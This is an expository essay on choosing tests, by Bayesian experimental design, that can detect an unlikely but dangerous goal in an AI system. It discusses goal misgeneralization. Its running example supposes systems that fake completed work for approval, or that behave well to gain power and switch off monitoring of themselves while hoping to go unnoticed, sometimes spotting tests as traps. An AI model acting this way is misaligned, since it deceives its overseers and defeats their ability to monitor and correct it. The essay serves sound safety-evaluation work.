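# Choosing tests that can catch an unlikely but dangerous goal in an AI system

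## Goal hypotheses, tests and the usual rules for choosing between tests

Before relying on a trained AI system, people usually test it by putting it in situations they choose and watching what it does. Many of these tests measure ability. Others try to find out what the system is trying to achieve and whether its developers wanted that, which is harder to observe. Nobody has the time or money to run every test of this second kind, so testers have to choose. Statisticians have studied how to choose experiments for decades, under the name of experimental design, and their methods carry over to AI systems fairly directly. The tester lists the possible explanations for the system's behavior, gives each a probability, and picks the experiment that should do most to distinguish them. The common methods weight each explanation by its probability, so an unlikely one has little influence on the choice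 of test, even if overlooking it would be disastrous.

### Why training leaves several goals possible

Most current AI systems are built with deep learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until the system's behaviour scores well on the training material. The score depends only on behaviour, so two systems that behave the same way in training get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere.

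Researchers use CoinRun, a platform video game, for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with numerical rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" require the same moves in every training level, so no amount of reward in those levels can favour one goal over the other. *CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent's behaviour suits both the intended reward function and a second one in the training environments, but only the second in the test environments.

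Language models can also learn an unintended goal that fits their examples. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. In each dialogue the computer asks for the missing values and then answers. Both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit all ten dialogues. When the researchers gave Gopher expressions with nothing missing, such as 6 + 2, it asked questions such as "What's 6?"

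That mistake is harmless. Shah and colleagues also describe two hypothetical systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent, where the same ambiguity would matter a great deal. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has an undesired goal but knows that bad behaviour could get it shut down, so it behaves well for now. The two act exactly alike in training. An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists more motives that training could leave in place: a wish for reward or influence for its own sake, a wish for influence as a means to some long-term end, or a mix of habits that happened to score well. If training favours a single best way of behaving, the optimal version of each would behave that way, and the differences would appear in deployment.

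### What a test has to predict

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible account of what a trained system is trying to achieve, specific enough to predict how the system would behave in a test. It can be true even if the system has no wishes and no part of the network encodes the goal. A *test* is a situation the tester puts the system in, where some outcomes are more likely under one goal hypothesis than another.

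The last condition rules out many tests. A hundred more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not show which goal the agent has, because it would behave the same way under either goal. The tester has to separate two things that have always appeared together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an environment in which a language model agent must collect a key to open the door that blocks its path. An agent would collect the key whether it pursued only the task or was also drawn to keys. The experimenters then removed the door and left the key in place, although it was now useless. The key still influenced the agent's behaviour. The experimenters suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

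These predictions are rarely certain, because the same system may act differently from one run to the next, and a system with good goals may still make mistakes. So the tester assigns a probability to each outcome of every test under every goal hypothesis. Many tests have only two outcomes. A *flag* counts against the system, and a *clean result* is the absence of a flag.

*Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) states the general problem and its assumptions. Exactly one of a finite list of hypotheses is true, and each has a probability before testing starts. The tester can choose among finitely many actions and knows the distribution of observations for every action under every hypothesis. Given the true hypothesis, successive observations are independent.

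These are all simplifications when applied to an AI system's goals, and some are rough. Goals need not be separate items on a list. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it and shields protected it. They trained it only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it favoured shields less strongly than an agent whose only goal was to collect them. Its goal, so far as it had one, was somewhere between "shields while there are monsters" and "shields always".

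The bigger assumption is that the outcome distributions are known. Behaviour can be predicted from a goal only together with beliefs, such as whether anyone is watching. Someone observing a dog can more or less take its drives for granted and work out its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often uncertain at the same time, so its behaviour leaves both very underdetermined. A usable goal hypothesis must therefore also specify what the system believes about its situation.

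### Updating on an outcome

Go back to CoinRun and suppose that a tester thinks "coin" is the agent's goal with probability 0.8, and "end of the level" with probability 0.2. These are the *priors*, the probabilities before the test. The tester moves the coin to the middle of a level and watches whether the agent runs past it. A coin-seeking agent would do so with probability 0.1, through clumsiness, and an end-seeking agent with probability 0.9. (All four numbers are made up.)

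The agent runs past. The probability of that outcome under a hypothesis is the hypothesis's *likelihood*: 0.1 for "coin", 0.9 for "end". Bayes' theorem gives the *posterior*, the probability after the test. Write pᵢ for the prior of hypothesis i and Pᵢ(y) for the probability of outcome y if i is true. Then

posterior of i = pᵢ Pᵢ(y) / Σⱼ pⱼ Pⱼ(y)

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "coin" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "end", which sum to 0.26. After one run, the posteriors are therefore 0.08/0.26 = 0.31 for "coin" and 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 for "end", so "end" is now more probable than "coin".

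The *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer more quickly. The outcome was 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable under "end" as under "coin". The odds of "end" against "coin" were 1 to 4 before the test, and multiplying by 9 makes them 9 to 4. The ratio depends on the test and its outcome but not on the prior, so two testers with different priors can agree on the ratio and still disagree about the conclusion. In an ordinary training level the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Ginebra (2007) argues in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that, given a few minimal requirements, measuring the information in an experiment means measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary.

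The same arithmetic works when the hypotheses form a continuum. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied it to a language model they had trained to produce less toxic text. Their hypotheses were reward functions, many of which could explain the model's behaviour. They started from a broad prior and updated it on successive batches of paired completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. A narrower posterior meant that fewer reward functions remained plausible. The researchers had divided their dataset into these batches beforehand, whereas a tester who can design the next situation must also decide what to try.

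### Three standard rules

**Expected information gain.** Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed to value an experiment by the uncertainty it removes. For uncertainty he drew on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where the measure is *entropy*:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and 1 bit when there are two and they are equally probable. The tester doesn't know the outcome in advance, so the score of a test is an average over the outcomes it might have:

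expected information gain = H(prior) − Σ P(y) × H(posterior after y), summed over the outcomes y

P(y) is the overall probability of the outcome, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' theorem. In the CoinRun case, the priors of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the agent runs past the coin, the entropy rises to 0.89 bits, because the tester was fairly confident before and is now less so. If the agent stops for the coin, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. These outcomes have probabilities 0.26 and 0.74, so the average entropy after the test is 0.36 bits, about half the original. This average is never higher than the entropy before the test, even though a single outcome can raise the entropy.

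There is a second way to write the same quantity, and it shows more plainly where the prior comes in. It needs a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions lie, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) = Σ Pᵢ(y) log₂ [Pᵢ(y) / Pⱼ(y)], summed over the outcomes y

This is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of i against j when i is true. It is zero if the two hypotheses make identical predictions. As *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) sets out, expected information gain equals

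Σᵢ pᵢ D(Pᵢ‖P)

where P is the average prediction of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. A test does well on this formula if the probable hypotheses make predictions that stand out from the average. Change the priors and the same test gets a different score.

Expected information gain is still widely used, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives one reason for its appeal. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each hypothesis and is scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one, a rule that rewards honest reporting. Expected information gain is how much the forecaster can expect that score to improve after seeing the test result. Lindley proposed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to make a decision. But a developer who tests a system before release has to decide whether to release it, and expected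 information gain does not account for how bad a wrong decision would be.

**The Box-Hill pairwise score.** This rule came out of work on rival scientific models. According to *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes software for that purpose, an earlier rule of 1965 told the experimenter to measure wherever the models' predictions differ most. Box and Hill objected in 1967 that this leaves out experimental noise and the uncertainty in each model's parameters. They proposed to look at the change in the entropy of the model probabilities instead, which is Lindley's idea applied to a list of models. The expected change can be hard to compute, and Box and Hill derived an upper bound that is much easier to handle. For a list of goal hypotheses the bound reads

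Box-Hill score = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) + D(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ)], summed over all pairs of hypotheses

The second formula for information gain compares each hypothesis's predictions with the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, while the pairwise sum compares them with each other hypothesis's predictions separately. The divergence from the average is never larger than the average of the separate divergences, so the pairwise sum is an upper bound on the information gain. The sum includes both directions because the divergence is asymmetric. The evidence we would expect against j if i were true can differ from the evidence we would expect against i if j were true.

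The pairwise form is useful in practice because it shows which two hypotheses a test tells apart and how much each pair contributes. Information gain can never exceed the initial entropy, but the Box-Hill score has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if one hypothesis with a positive prior rules out an outcome that another allows, so a tester who carelessly sets a probability to zero will get a meaningless top-ranked test. *GPdoemd* raises a different concern about any method that uses only the models' relative probabilities. Such a method ranks the models against each other and in effect rejects all but the least inaccurate. The probabilities will add up to 1 even if the system's real goal is missing from the list.

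**Generalized binary search.** Anyone who has played twenty questions knows the idea. With eight equally likely candidates and reliable yes-or-no answers, the best question has four candidates on each side, and three such questions settle the matter. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses the rule for cases where a perfectly even question may not exist. Let hᵢ(t) be +1 if hypothesis i predicts a flag in test t, and −1 if it predicts a clean result. The tester picks the test with the smallest value of

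|Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ(t)|

which is zero when the hypotheses on the two sides carry equal probability. In the simplest version all hypotheses count equally and each answer strikes out those that it contradicts. Nowak also treats unreliable answers. There the tester keeps every hypothesis, shifts probability towards those that agreed with the answer, and chooses the next test by the updated probabilities. Where the predictions are themselves probabilities, hᵢ(t) stands for the more probable outcome.

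Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so a rule that looks one step ahead is a compromise, though often a good one. Nowak proves that, under certain conditions on how the available questions relate to one another, the number of questions such a rule needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

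Mussmann (2018) notes in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* that, for yes-or-no tests, the most even split also gives the greatest information gain. That holds when answers are reliable, but the two rules can disagree when tests are noisy. A test may split the hypotheses evenly and still be nearly worthless if the probability of a "yes" is 0.51 under one half and 0.49 under the other.

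All three are *prior-averaged criteria*, which score a test by its average benefit over the goal hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. A hypothesis with a very small prior therefore has little influence on the choice.

### The running example

Suppose a developer has trained an AI system to carry out tasks and has three goal hypotheses about it. The system may have the *intended* goal, which is to do the tasks properly. It may be *approval-seeking* and aim for good grades from whoever checks its work, whether or not the work deserves them. Or it may be *power-seeking* and do good work for now because that brings it wider access and less supervision. The last is the *dangerous hypothesis*. It has a low prior, but wrongly dismissing it would be very harmful.

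Two tests are available. In the *grading test*, the system gets a task it can't complete properly and an easy way to make the result look complete. The test flags the system if it fakes the result. In the *oversight test*, the system comes across a way to switch off the monitoring of its own actions, apparently without being noticed. The test flags the system if it switches the monitoring off.

| Goal hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a flag in the grading test | Probability of a flag in the oversight test |
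|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Approval-seeking | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Power-seeking | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Only the priors add up to 1. Each of the other figures is the share of runs in which the test would flag a system with that goal, and the probability of a clean result is 1 minus that share.

An approval-seeking system readily fakes results but gains nothing from switching off the monitoring, so the oversight test flags it no more often than a system with the intended goal, which switches off the monitoring only by accident. A power-seeking system switches off the monitoring in 60% of runs of the oversight test and holds back in the rest, perhaps because it suspects a trap. In the grading test it has a reputation to protect, so it fakes results no more often than a system with the intended goal. The likelihood ratio between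 those two goals is therefore 1 for either outcome of the grading test, and the odds between them stay at 60 to 1 however often the developer repeats it.

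## Checking whether a test plan neglects the dangerous hypothesis

Under all three standard rules, a developer who can run only one test should choose the grading test, even though the oversight test can distinguish a power-seeking system from one with the intended goal and the grading test can't. The calculations show why the grading test ranks higher, and a developer can use the same few numbers to check whether an existing test plan neglects the dangerous hypothesis.

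### Information gain in the running example

When a test has only two outcomes, its expected information gain is quick to calculate. It is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that would remain if the developer already knew the system's goal. This difference is the part of the outcome's entropy that comes from not knowing the goal, and it equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the goal.

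In the grading test, the probability of a flag is 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.412, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.978 bits. Knowing the goal would reduce that to 0.469 bits, whichever of the three goals it is, so the information gain is 0.509 bits. In the oversight test, the probability of a flag is 0.0555 and the outcome has an entropy of 0.309 bits. Knowing the goal would reduce that to 0.293 bits on average, a gain of 0.016 bits. The grading test therefore scores about 32 times as high.

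The other formula for information gain, Σᵢ pᵢ D(Pᵢ‖P), splits these totals by hypothesis, with D as the divergence from the average prediction.

| Goal hypothesis | Prior | Grading: D | Grading: prior × D | Oversight: D | Oversight: prior × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.60 | 0.348 | 0.209 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Approval-seeking | 0.39 | 0.759 | 0.296 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Power-seeking | 0.01 | 0.348 | 0.003 | 1.565 | 0.0156 |
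| Total | | | 0.509 | | 0.016 |

The largest D in the table is 1.565 bits, for power-seeking in the oversight test. If the system is power-seeking, a run of this test is much more informative than any other available run. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces the 1.565 bits to about 0.016.

*Basic Experiment Planning via Information Metrics* (2012) explains that expected information includes hugely surprising outcomes but weights them by their vanishingly small probability, so the best-scoring experiments are those whose outcome is close to a coin toss. A flag rate of 41% is much closer to a coin toss than one of 5.5%.

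### The 0.081-bit ceiling

A better oversight test would not fix this. Consider only the question of whether the system is power-seeking. Before any test, the entropy of that question is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.081 bits

Entropy can't fall below zero, so the expected information from any test about whether a hypothesis with a 1% prior is true is at most 0.081 bits. An oversight test that flagged every power-seeking system and no others would yield this maximum, which is less than a sixth of what the imperfect grading test yields. The maximum is 0.011 bits for a prior of 0.1% and 0.0015 bits for a prior of 0.01%.

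The developer starts with 1.04 bits of uncertainty over all three goals. About 0.96 of those bits are about whether the system has the intended goal or seeks approval, so choosing tests by counting bits will focus the effort on that question.

Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, give a more extreme example, with two hypotheses whose prior probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 and a choice of two experiments. In the first experiment, one result occurs 1% of the time if the rare hypothesis is true and never if the common one is, so seeing it would prove the rare hypothesis. In the second, the result that most favours the rare hypothesis is 9 times as probable under it as under the common one, and would raise its probability only from 0.1% to 0.9%. The second experiment still scores higher on the entropy criterion, at about 0.0025 bits against 0.0001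 for the first. Jones and Meng call their example somewhat contrived. The first experiment, which they favour, has some chance of identifying the rare hypothesis, but would miss it 99 times in 100 even if it were true.

### The other two rules

In the Box-Hill score, the pair "intended and approval-seeking" has a weight of 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.234, while the two pairs that include power-seeking have weights of 0.006 and 0.0039. The divergences in the two directions add up to 5.07 bits for each pair that the grading test separates and 2.66 bits for each pair that the oversight test separates. So

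grading test: (0.234 + 0.0039) × 5.07 = 1.21

oversight test: (0.006 + 0.0039) × 2.66 = 0.026

The ratio is now about 46. The Box-Hill score has no upper limit, so an accurate enough oversight test could in principle make up the difference. It would need a divergence of about 122 bits instead of 2.66, which means false-positive and false-negative rates of around one in two billion billion each.

*GPdoemd* reports a 2010 objection to this score by Michalik and colleagues, who argued that it favours experiments in which the models' predictions fall into clusters. Such an experiment can show which cluster is right but can't distinguish between the models in that cluster. The grading test has this problem because the intended goal and power-seeking lead to identical predictions, which puts them in the same cluster.

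Some criteria leave out the model probabilities, including one that *GPdoemd* traces to Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti in 1983. If the developer dropped the priors from the Box-Hill score, the grading test would lead by 10.1 to 5.3, a ratio of about 2. But every goal on the list would then count equally, including any far-fetched one that somebody added for completeness.

Generalized binary search also chooses the grading test. The imbalance between the two sides is |0.39 − 0.61| = 0.22 for the grading test and |0.01 − 0.99| = 0.98 for the oversight test, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

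### Updating helps, if testing goes on long enough

These scores are for the first run. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) notes that in sequential use the experimenter replaces the priors with the posteriors given the data so far, and the ranking can change.

If the grading test comes back clean twice, the probability of approval-seeking falls to 0.8%, and a third run would reveal little. Its expected gain is 0.020 bits, compared with 0.026 for the oversight test, so a developer who follows the rule should switch to the oversight test after only two grading runs.

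By this point, though, the intended goal has a probability of 97.6%. According to *GPdoemd*, experimenters using Box and Hill's method continue until one model's probability is close to 1 or the budget runs out. A developer who considers 95% close enough would stop after the second clean result, without ever running the oversight test. The probability of power-seeking would then be 1.6%, higher than before testing began. A developer who required 99% would have had to run the oversight test, because clean grading results alone can never raise the intended goal's probability above 98.4%.

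Adding other probable goals to the list lengthens the wait, which can become very long. At a prior of 1%, even a perfect test for power-seeking alone has an expected yield of only 0.081 bits, so any test expected to yield more than that about the probable goals goes first. With unlimited testing, the rule would eventually test every hypothesis that the available tests can distinguish, so neglect arises mostly because the budget runs out or testing stops before then.

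### A check for an existing plan

The check requires the list of planned runs and the table of outcome probabilities. It doesn't require any costs. For each goal hypothesis that would worry the developer:

1. Find its closest harmless rival, meaning the harmless hypothesis that the planned tests would have most trouble telling apart from it.
2. Count the runs in tests whose outcome probabilities clearly differ between the two, and divide by the total number of runs. This is the share of the budget that separates them. If some runs cost much more than others, use money or hours instead.
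3. Assume that the worrying hypothesis is true, and work out the probability that the plan would end without the result that makes the developer act. This is the probability of a miss.

Suppose that the developer has 20 runs and divides them in advance, roughly in proportion to the first-run information gains, into 19 grading runs and 1 oversight run. Dividing runs this way is a crude habit, not based on any of the three rules. The developer will conclude that the system is approval-seeking if more than half of the grading runs raise a flag, and will investigate it for power-seeking if any oversight run does. In both cases, the closest harmless rival is the intended goal. The table compares this plan with one that moves four runs from the grading test to the oversight test.

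| Plan | Hypothesis | Share of runs that separate it from "intended" | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 grading, 1 oversight | Approval-seeking | 95% | 0.0004% |
| 19 grading, 1 oversight | Power-seeking | 5% | 40% |
| 15 grading, 5 oversight | Approval-seeking | 75% | 0.003% |
| 15 grading, 5 oversight | Power-seeking | 25% | 1% |

The original plan uses its last few grading runs on a question that the earlier runs have already settled. Moving those runs to the oversight test barely reduces the chance of detecting approval-seeking, and it lowers the probability of missing power-seeking from 40% to 1%. It also produces more false alarms, because the probability that a system with the intended goal trips the oversight test at least once rises from 5% to 23%.

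The developer needs both the share and the miss probability, because a plan can devote half its budget to separating two hypotheses and still achieve little if the tests are so noisy that flag rates under the two hypotheses differ only slightly. The miss probability should count only flags from tests that separate the two hypotheses. A power-seeking system would have an 86% chance of raising at least one flag in 19 grading runs, but so would a system with the intended goal, and the developer would rightly attribute the flag to clumsiness. If the plan contained only grading runs, the share would be 0% and the miss probability 100%, however many runs there were.

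The 1% in the last row also depends on the runs being independent. A system that recognises the oversight test as a trap in one run will probably recognise it in the next, so the true figure is likely higher.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The scores and the check all use estimated probabilities. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) studied how inaccurate estimates affect adaptive design optimization. This method from psychology chooses each question for a participant by expected information gain, given the answers so far. It uses the prior as the starting point for inference and also to predict which answers are likely, which affects the choice of questions.

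In simulations that estimated a number, such as a person's ability or rate of forgetting, the method outperformed a fixed set of questions, even when both started from the same wrong prior.

The results were worse for choosing between models. The simulated experiments were meant to determine whether people's memories fade along a power-law or an exponential curve. The prior correctly gave each model a probability of 0.5, but Sloman and colleagues deliberately misspecified the spread of parameter values within each model, and so the behaviour to expect from it. The analysis then began by favouring the wrong model, and this bias was worse with adaptive questioning than with a fixed schedule. In one setting the results could mislead an experimenter for at least 80 trials. Adaptive questioning selects the questions on which the models seem to disagree most. With a bad prior, that apparent disagreement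 is partly an error, and the method doesn't look for questions that might expose it.

A goal hypothesis has the same weakness. "Power-seeking" covers both systems that would switch off the monitoring at the first opportunity and systems that would wait for months, and the 0.60 chance of taking the bait in the running example is a guess at the average across them. If the real system is patient and almost never takes the bait, the developer will wrongly count each clean oversight run as evidence against power-seeking. Five clean runs would lower its probability from 1% to about 0.013%, and further clean runs would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

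Sloman and colleagues did not study the case where the prior on a model is too low, so their results don't bear directly on the 1%, but their practical advice still applies. They recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand, with data from several different populations, to see whether it reliably finds the true model. For a test plan, that means recalculating the chance of a miss for different versions of the dangerous system. If a power-seeking system triggers the oversight test in 20% of runs instead of 60%, the plan with five oversight runs misses it 33% of the time. Sloman and colleagues also tried to make the method more robust with a criterion that counts uncertainty about the parameters as well as about the model, but it seemed to help in one setting and do harm in another.

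Go and Isaac looked for a remedy in the scoring rule. Their *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* starts from a doctor with two blood tests. Test A practically never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an expected information gain of about 0.31 bits. At any lower probability, test B scores higher. At 1%, it scores 0.0134 bits and test A scores 0.0099. So a doctor who uses this score to choose a test for a rare condition will pick test B, which misses almost a fifth of cases. Test B scores higher because it gives fewer false alarms, and with 99 healthy patients for every sick one, that outweighs the misses in the average.

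Go and Isaac were worried about mistaken priors rather than the harm of a miss. They consider every prior q within a chosen distance ε of the stated prior p, so that D(q‖p) ≤ ε, and score each test by its lowest information gain across those priors. The probabilities of the outcomes under each hypothesis stay fixed. To keep the computation manageable, they replace the information gain with a linear approximation that is accurate near p. In the blood-test example, this method breaks the tie in favour of test B, because a slightly lower prior makes test A less informative than test B.

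This kind of caution backfires when a dangerous hypothesis has a small prior. In the running example, a distance of only 0.010 nats allows a prior that gives power-seeking zero probability. The oversight test's worst-case information gain is therefore zero, while the grading test still yields about 0.47 bits. Go and Isaac also define an optimistic variant, which uses the most favourable prior in the set. At the same distance, this variant could raise the probability of power-seeking to 2.7%, but the oversight test would then yield only about 0.04 bits, still far less than the grading test. They doubt that anyone could usually choose the right distance in advance.

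### When the standard allocation is right

None of this means the standard rules are mistaken. Sloman and colleagues point out that if the prior is right, choosing by information gain leads to correct inferences as quickly as possible on average. Jones and Meng likewise accept that maximising the expected fall in entropy is right from a Bayesian point of view. But they object that scientists usually want a test that performs well whichever hypothesis is true, and maximising an average over the hypotheses doesn't guarantee that.

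The running example supports the defence. Suppose the developer has one test run, must then name the system's goal, and regards every wrong answer as equally bad. Without a test, the best guess is "intended", which is wrong 40% of the time. With the grading test, the developer guesses "approval-seeking" after a flag and "intended" after a clean result, and is wrong only 10.9% of the time. With the oversight test, the error rate stays at 40%, because "intended" is still the best guess even after a flag, with a probability of 54%. Under these assumptions, the developer should run the grading test.

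Few developers would say that these errors are equally bad. A flag in the oversight test raises the probability of power-seeking from 1% to 11%. That is too little to change the best guess about the system's goal, but it could easily change the decision to release the system, and a test's value depends on the decisions it could change.

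## Writing down the decisions, the costs of error and the priors

To choose tests by the decisions they could change, the developer needs a list of possible decisions, the loss from each decision under each goal hypothesis, and a prior for each hypothesis. All of this is best written down before testing starts, because people who fill in the losses after seeing the results can pick values that justify what they already wanted to do.

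### The loss table

How sure one has to be that an AI system is safe depends on what people will use it for. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the problem with a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that the whole batch is free of live virus. That may be probable enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children, and the hypothesis about the batch doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. Likewise, a mistake about an AI system's goal does little harm if the system drafts meeting notes that somebody checks, and a great deal if it runs a company's servers unsupervised.

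The developer in the example has three options. *Release* means putting the system into general use now. *Retrain* means another round of training to cure approval-seeking, followed by release. *Withhold* means not using the system at all. The loss table gives the cost of each decision under each goal:

| Decision | Intended | Approval-seeking | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
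| Retrain | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Withhold | 20 | 20 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, like the others in the example. Each is the loss compared with the best decision for that goal, so every column contains a zero. Retraining a system that already has the intended goal wastes time and money, a loss of 2. Releasing an approval-seeking system has a loss of 10 because customers will rely on faked work until they notice. Withholding has a loss of 20 in the first two columns because the developer gives up a system that was already useful or that retraining would have made useful. Releasing a power-seeking system has a loss of 1,000 with or without retraining, assuming it would behave well during the extra training and keep its goal.

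The unit of loss is arbitrary, so multiplying the whole table by a positive number changes no decision. Adding the same amount to every entry in one column also changes no decision, because it raises the expected loss of all three decisions equally. Jeffrey notes that choosing between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. The developer therefore doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a disaster, but does have to say how many smaller mistakes would be equally bad. In this table, releasing one power-seeking system is as bad as wrongly withholding 50 good ones.

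With the priors of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the expected losses before any testing are

release: 0.60 × 0 + 0.39 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13.9

retrain: 0.60 × 2 + 0.39 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.2

withhold: 0.60 × 20 + 0.39 × 20 + 0.01 × 0 = 19.8

A developer who couldn't run any tests should retrain. Power-seeking accounts for 10 of the 11.2 units, despite its 1% prior. But it adds the same 10 units to releasing and retraining, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, only whether to withhold.

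If the other two goals keep their ratio of 60 to 39, withholding becomes the best decision once the probability of power-seeking passes about 1.8%. If the probability stays at 1%, withholding becomes best once the loss passes 1,860. The decision is fairly close, because both thresholds are less than twice the values in the example.

### Pair costs

The best decision is to release a system with the intended goal, retrain an approval-seeking one and withhold a power-seeking one. A developer who mistakes one of these goals for another will therefore make the wrong decision. The loss table gives the *pair cost*, which is the loss from treating one hypothesis as true when the other one is.

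| True goal | Treated as intended | Treated as approval-seeking | Treated as power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Approval-seeking | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Power-seeking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Statisticians who design experiments to tell models apart mostly use simpler losses. According to Hainy, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, the most popular measure is entropy, and another common one is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for choosing any wrong model and 0 for choosing the right one. They also mention a generalisation, a matrix with a different loss for each combination of true and chosen model, and the table of pair costs is such a matrix.

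Pair costs are asymmetric because the two possible mistakes lead to different actions. If the developer takes a power-seeking system for one with the intended goal, a harmful system goes into use, at a cost of 1,000. The opposite mistake leaves a useful system on the shelf, at a cost of 20, and the developer can still change its mind. Write cᵢⱼ for the loss from treating i as true when j is. If i and j are the only two candidates, the developer should act on i as long as

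pⱼ cᵢⱼ < pᵢ cⱼᵢ

When the two possibilities are the intended goal and power-seeking, this means releasing the system only while the odds of power-seeking are below 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be 50%.

Pair costs leave out compromises. Suppose the developer could also release the system to a few customers under close supervision, with losses of 6, 12 and 200 in the three columns. The expected loss would be 3.6 + 4.7 + 2.0 = 10.3, which beats retraining. Yet a supervised release is not the best decision under any single goal, so it never appears among the pair costs. A developer with options like this should work from the full loss table. (The running example leaves this option out.)

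### Hypotheses that call for the same decision

A developer might wonder whether a power-seeking system wants power for its own sake or as a means to something else. If releasing the system costs 1,000 either way and withholding it costs nothing, the pair cost between these two hypotheses is zero in both directions. A test that distinguishes them may provide many bits of information, but it can't improve the decision. The developer can therefore treat them as one hypothesis and add their priors together.

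The available options determine which hypotheses can be merged. If the developer could not retrain the system, the best choice for an approval-seeking system would be to release it, at a loss of 10 rather than 20. Release would then be the best choice under both the intended goal and approval-seeking. The grading test ranked first under all three standard rules because it separates those two goals, but distinguishing them would not help this developer if retraining were unavailable.

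Two kinds of system that call for the same decision should still be kept separate if the sizes of their losses differ a lot. Suppose releasing one kind of power-seeking system would cause a loss of 1,000 and releasing another kind would cause a loss of 100,000. A developer who was certain of having either kind would withhold the system. A developer who was uncertain should withhold it once the probability reached about 2% for the first kind, or about 0.02% for the second.

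Hypotheses that share a column in the loss table may still need separate rows in the table of outcome probabilities. Suppose the 1% prior for power-seeking is split evenly between reckless systems, which switch off the monitoring in 90% of runs, and cautious ones, which do so in 30%. The average is 60%, as in the running example. That average is enough for a single run, but over five runs it understates the chance that the monitoring is never switched off. A system that switched it off in 60% of runs would have a 1% chance of leaving it on in all five, while the mixture has an 8% chance, almost entirely because of the cautious systems.

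### Who should set the costs

The 1,000 in the loss table is a value judgement, and some testers may think that such judgements are not theirs to make. Philosophers of science have long argued about this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before they detonated the first atomic bomb, and whether they had framed the question that way.

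The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, and Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk.

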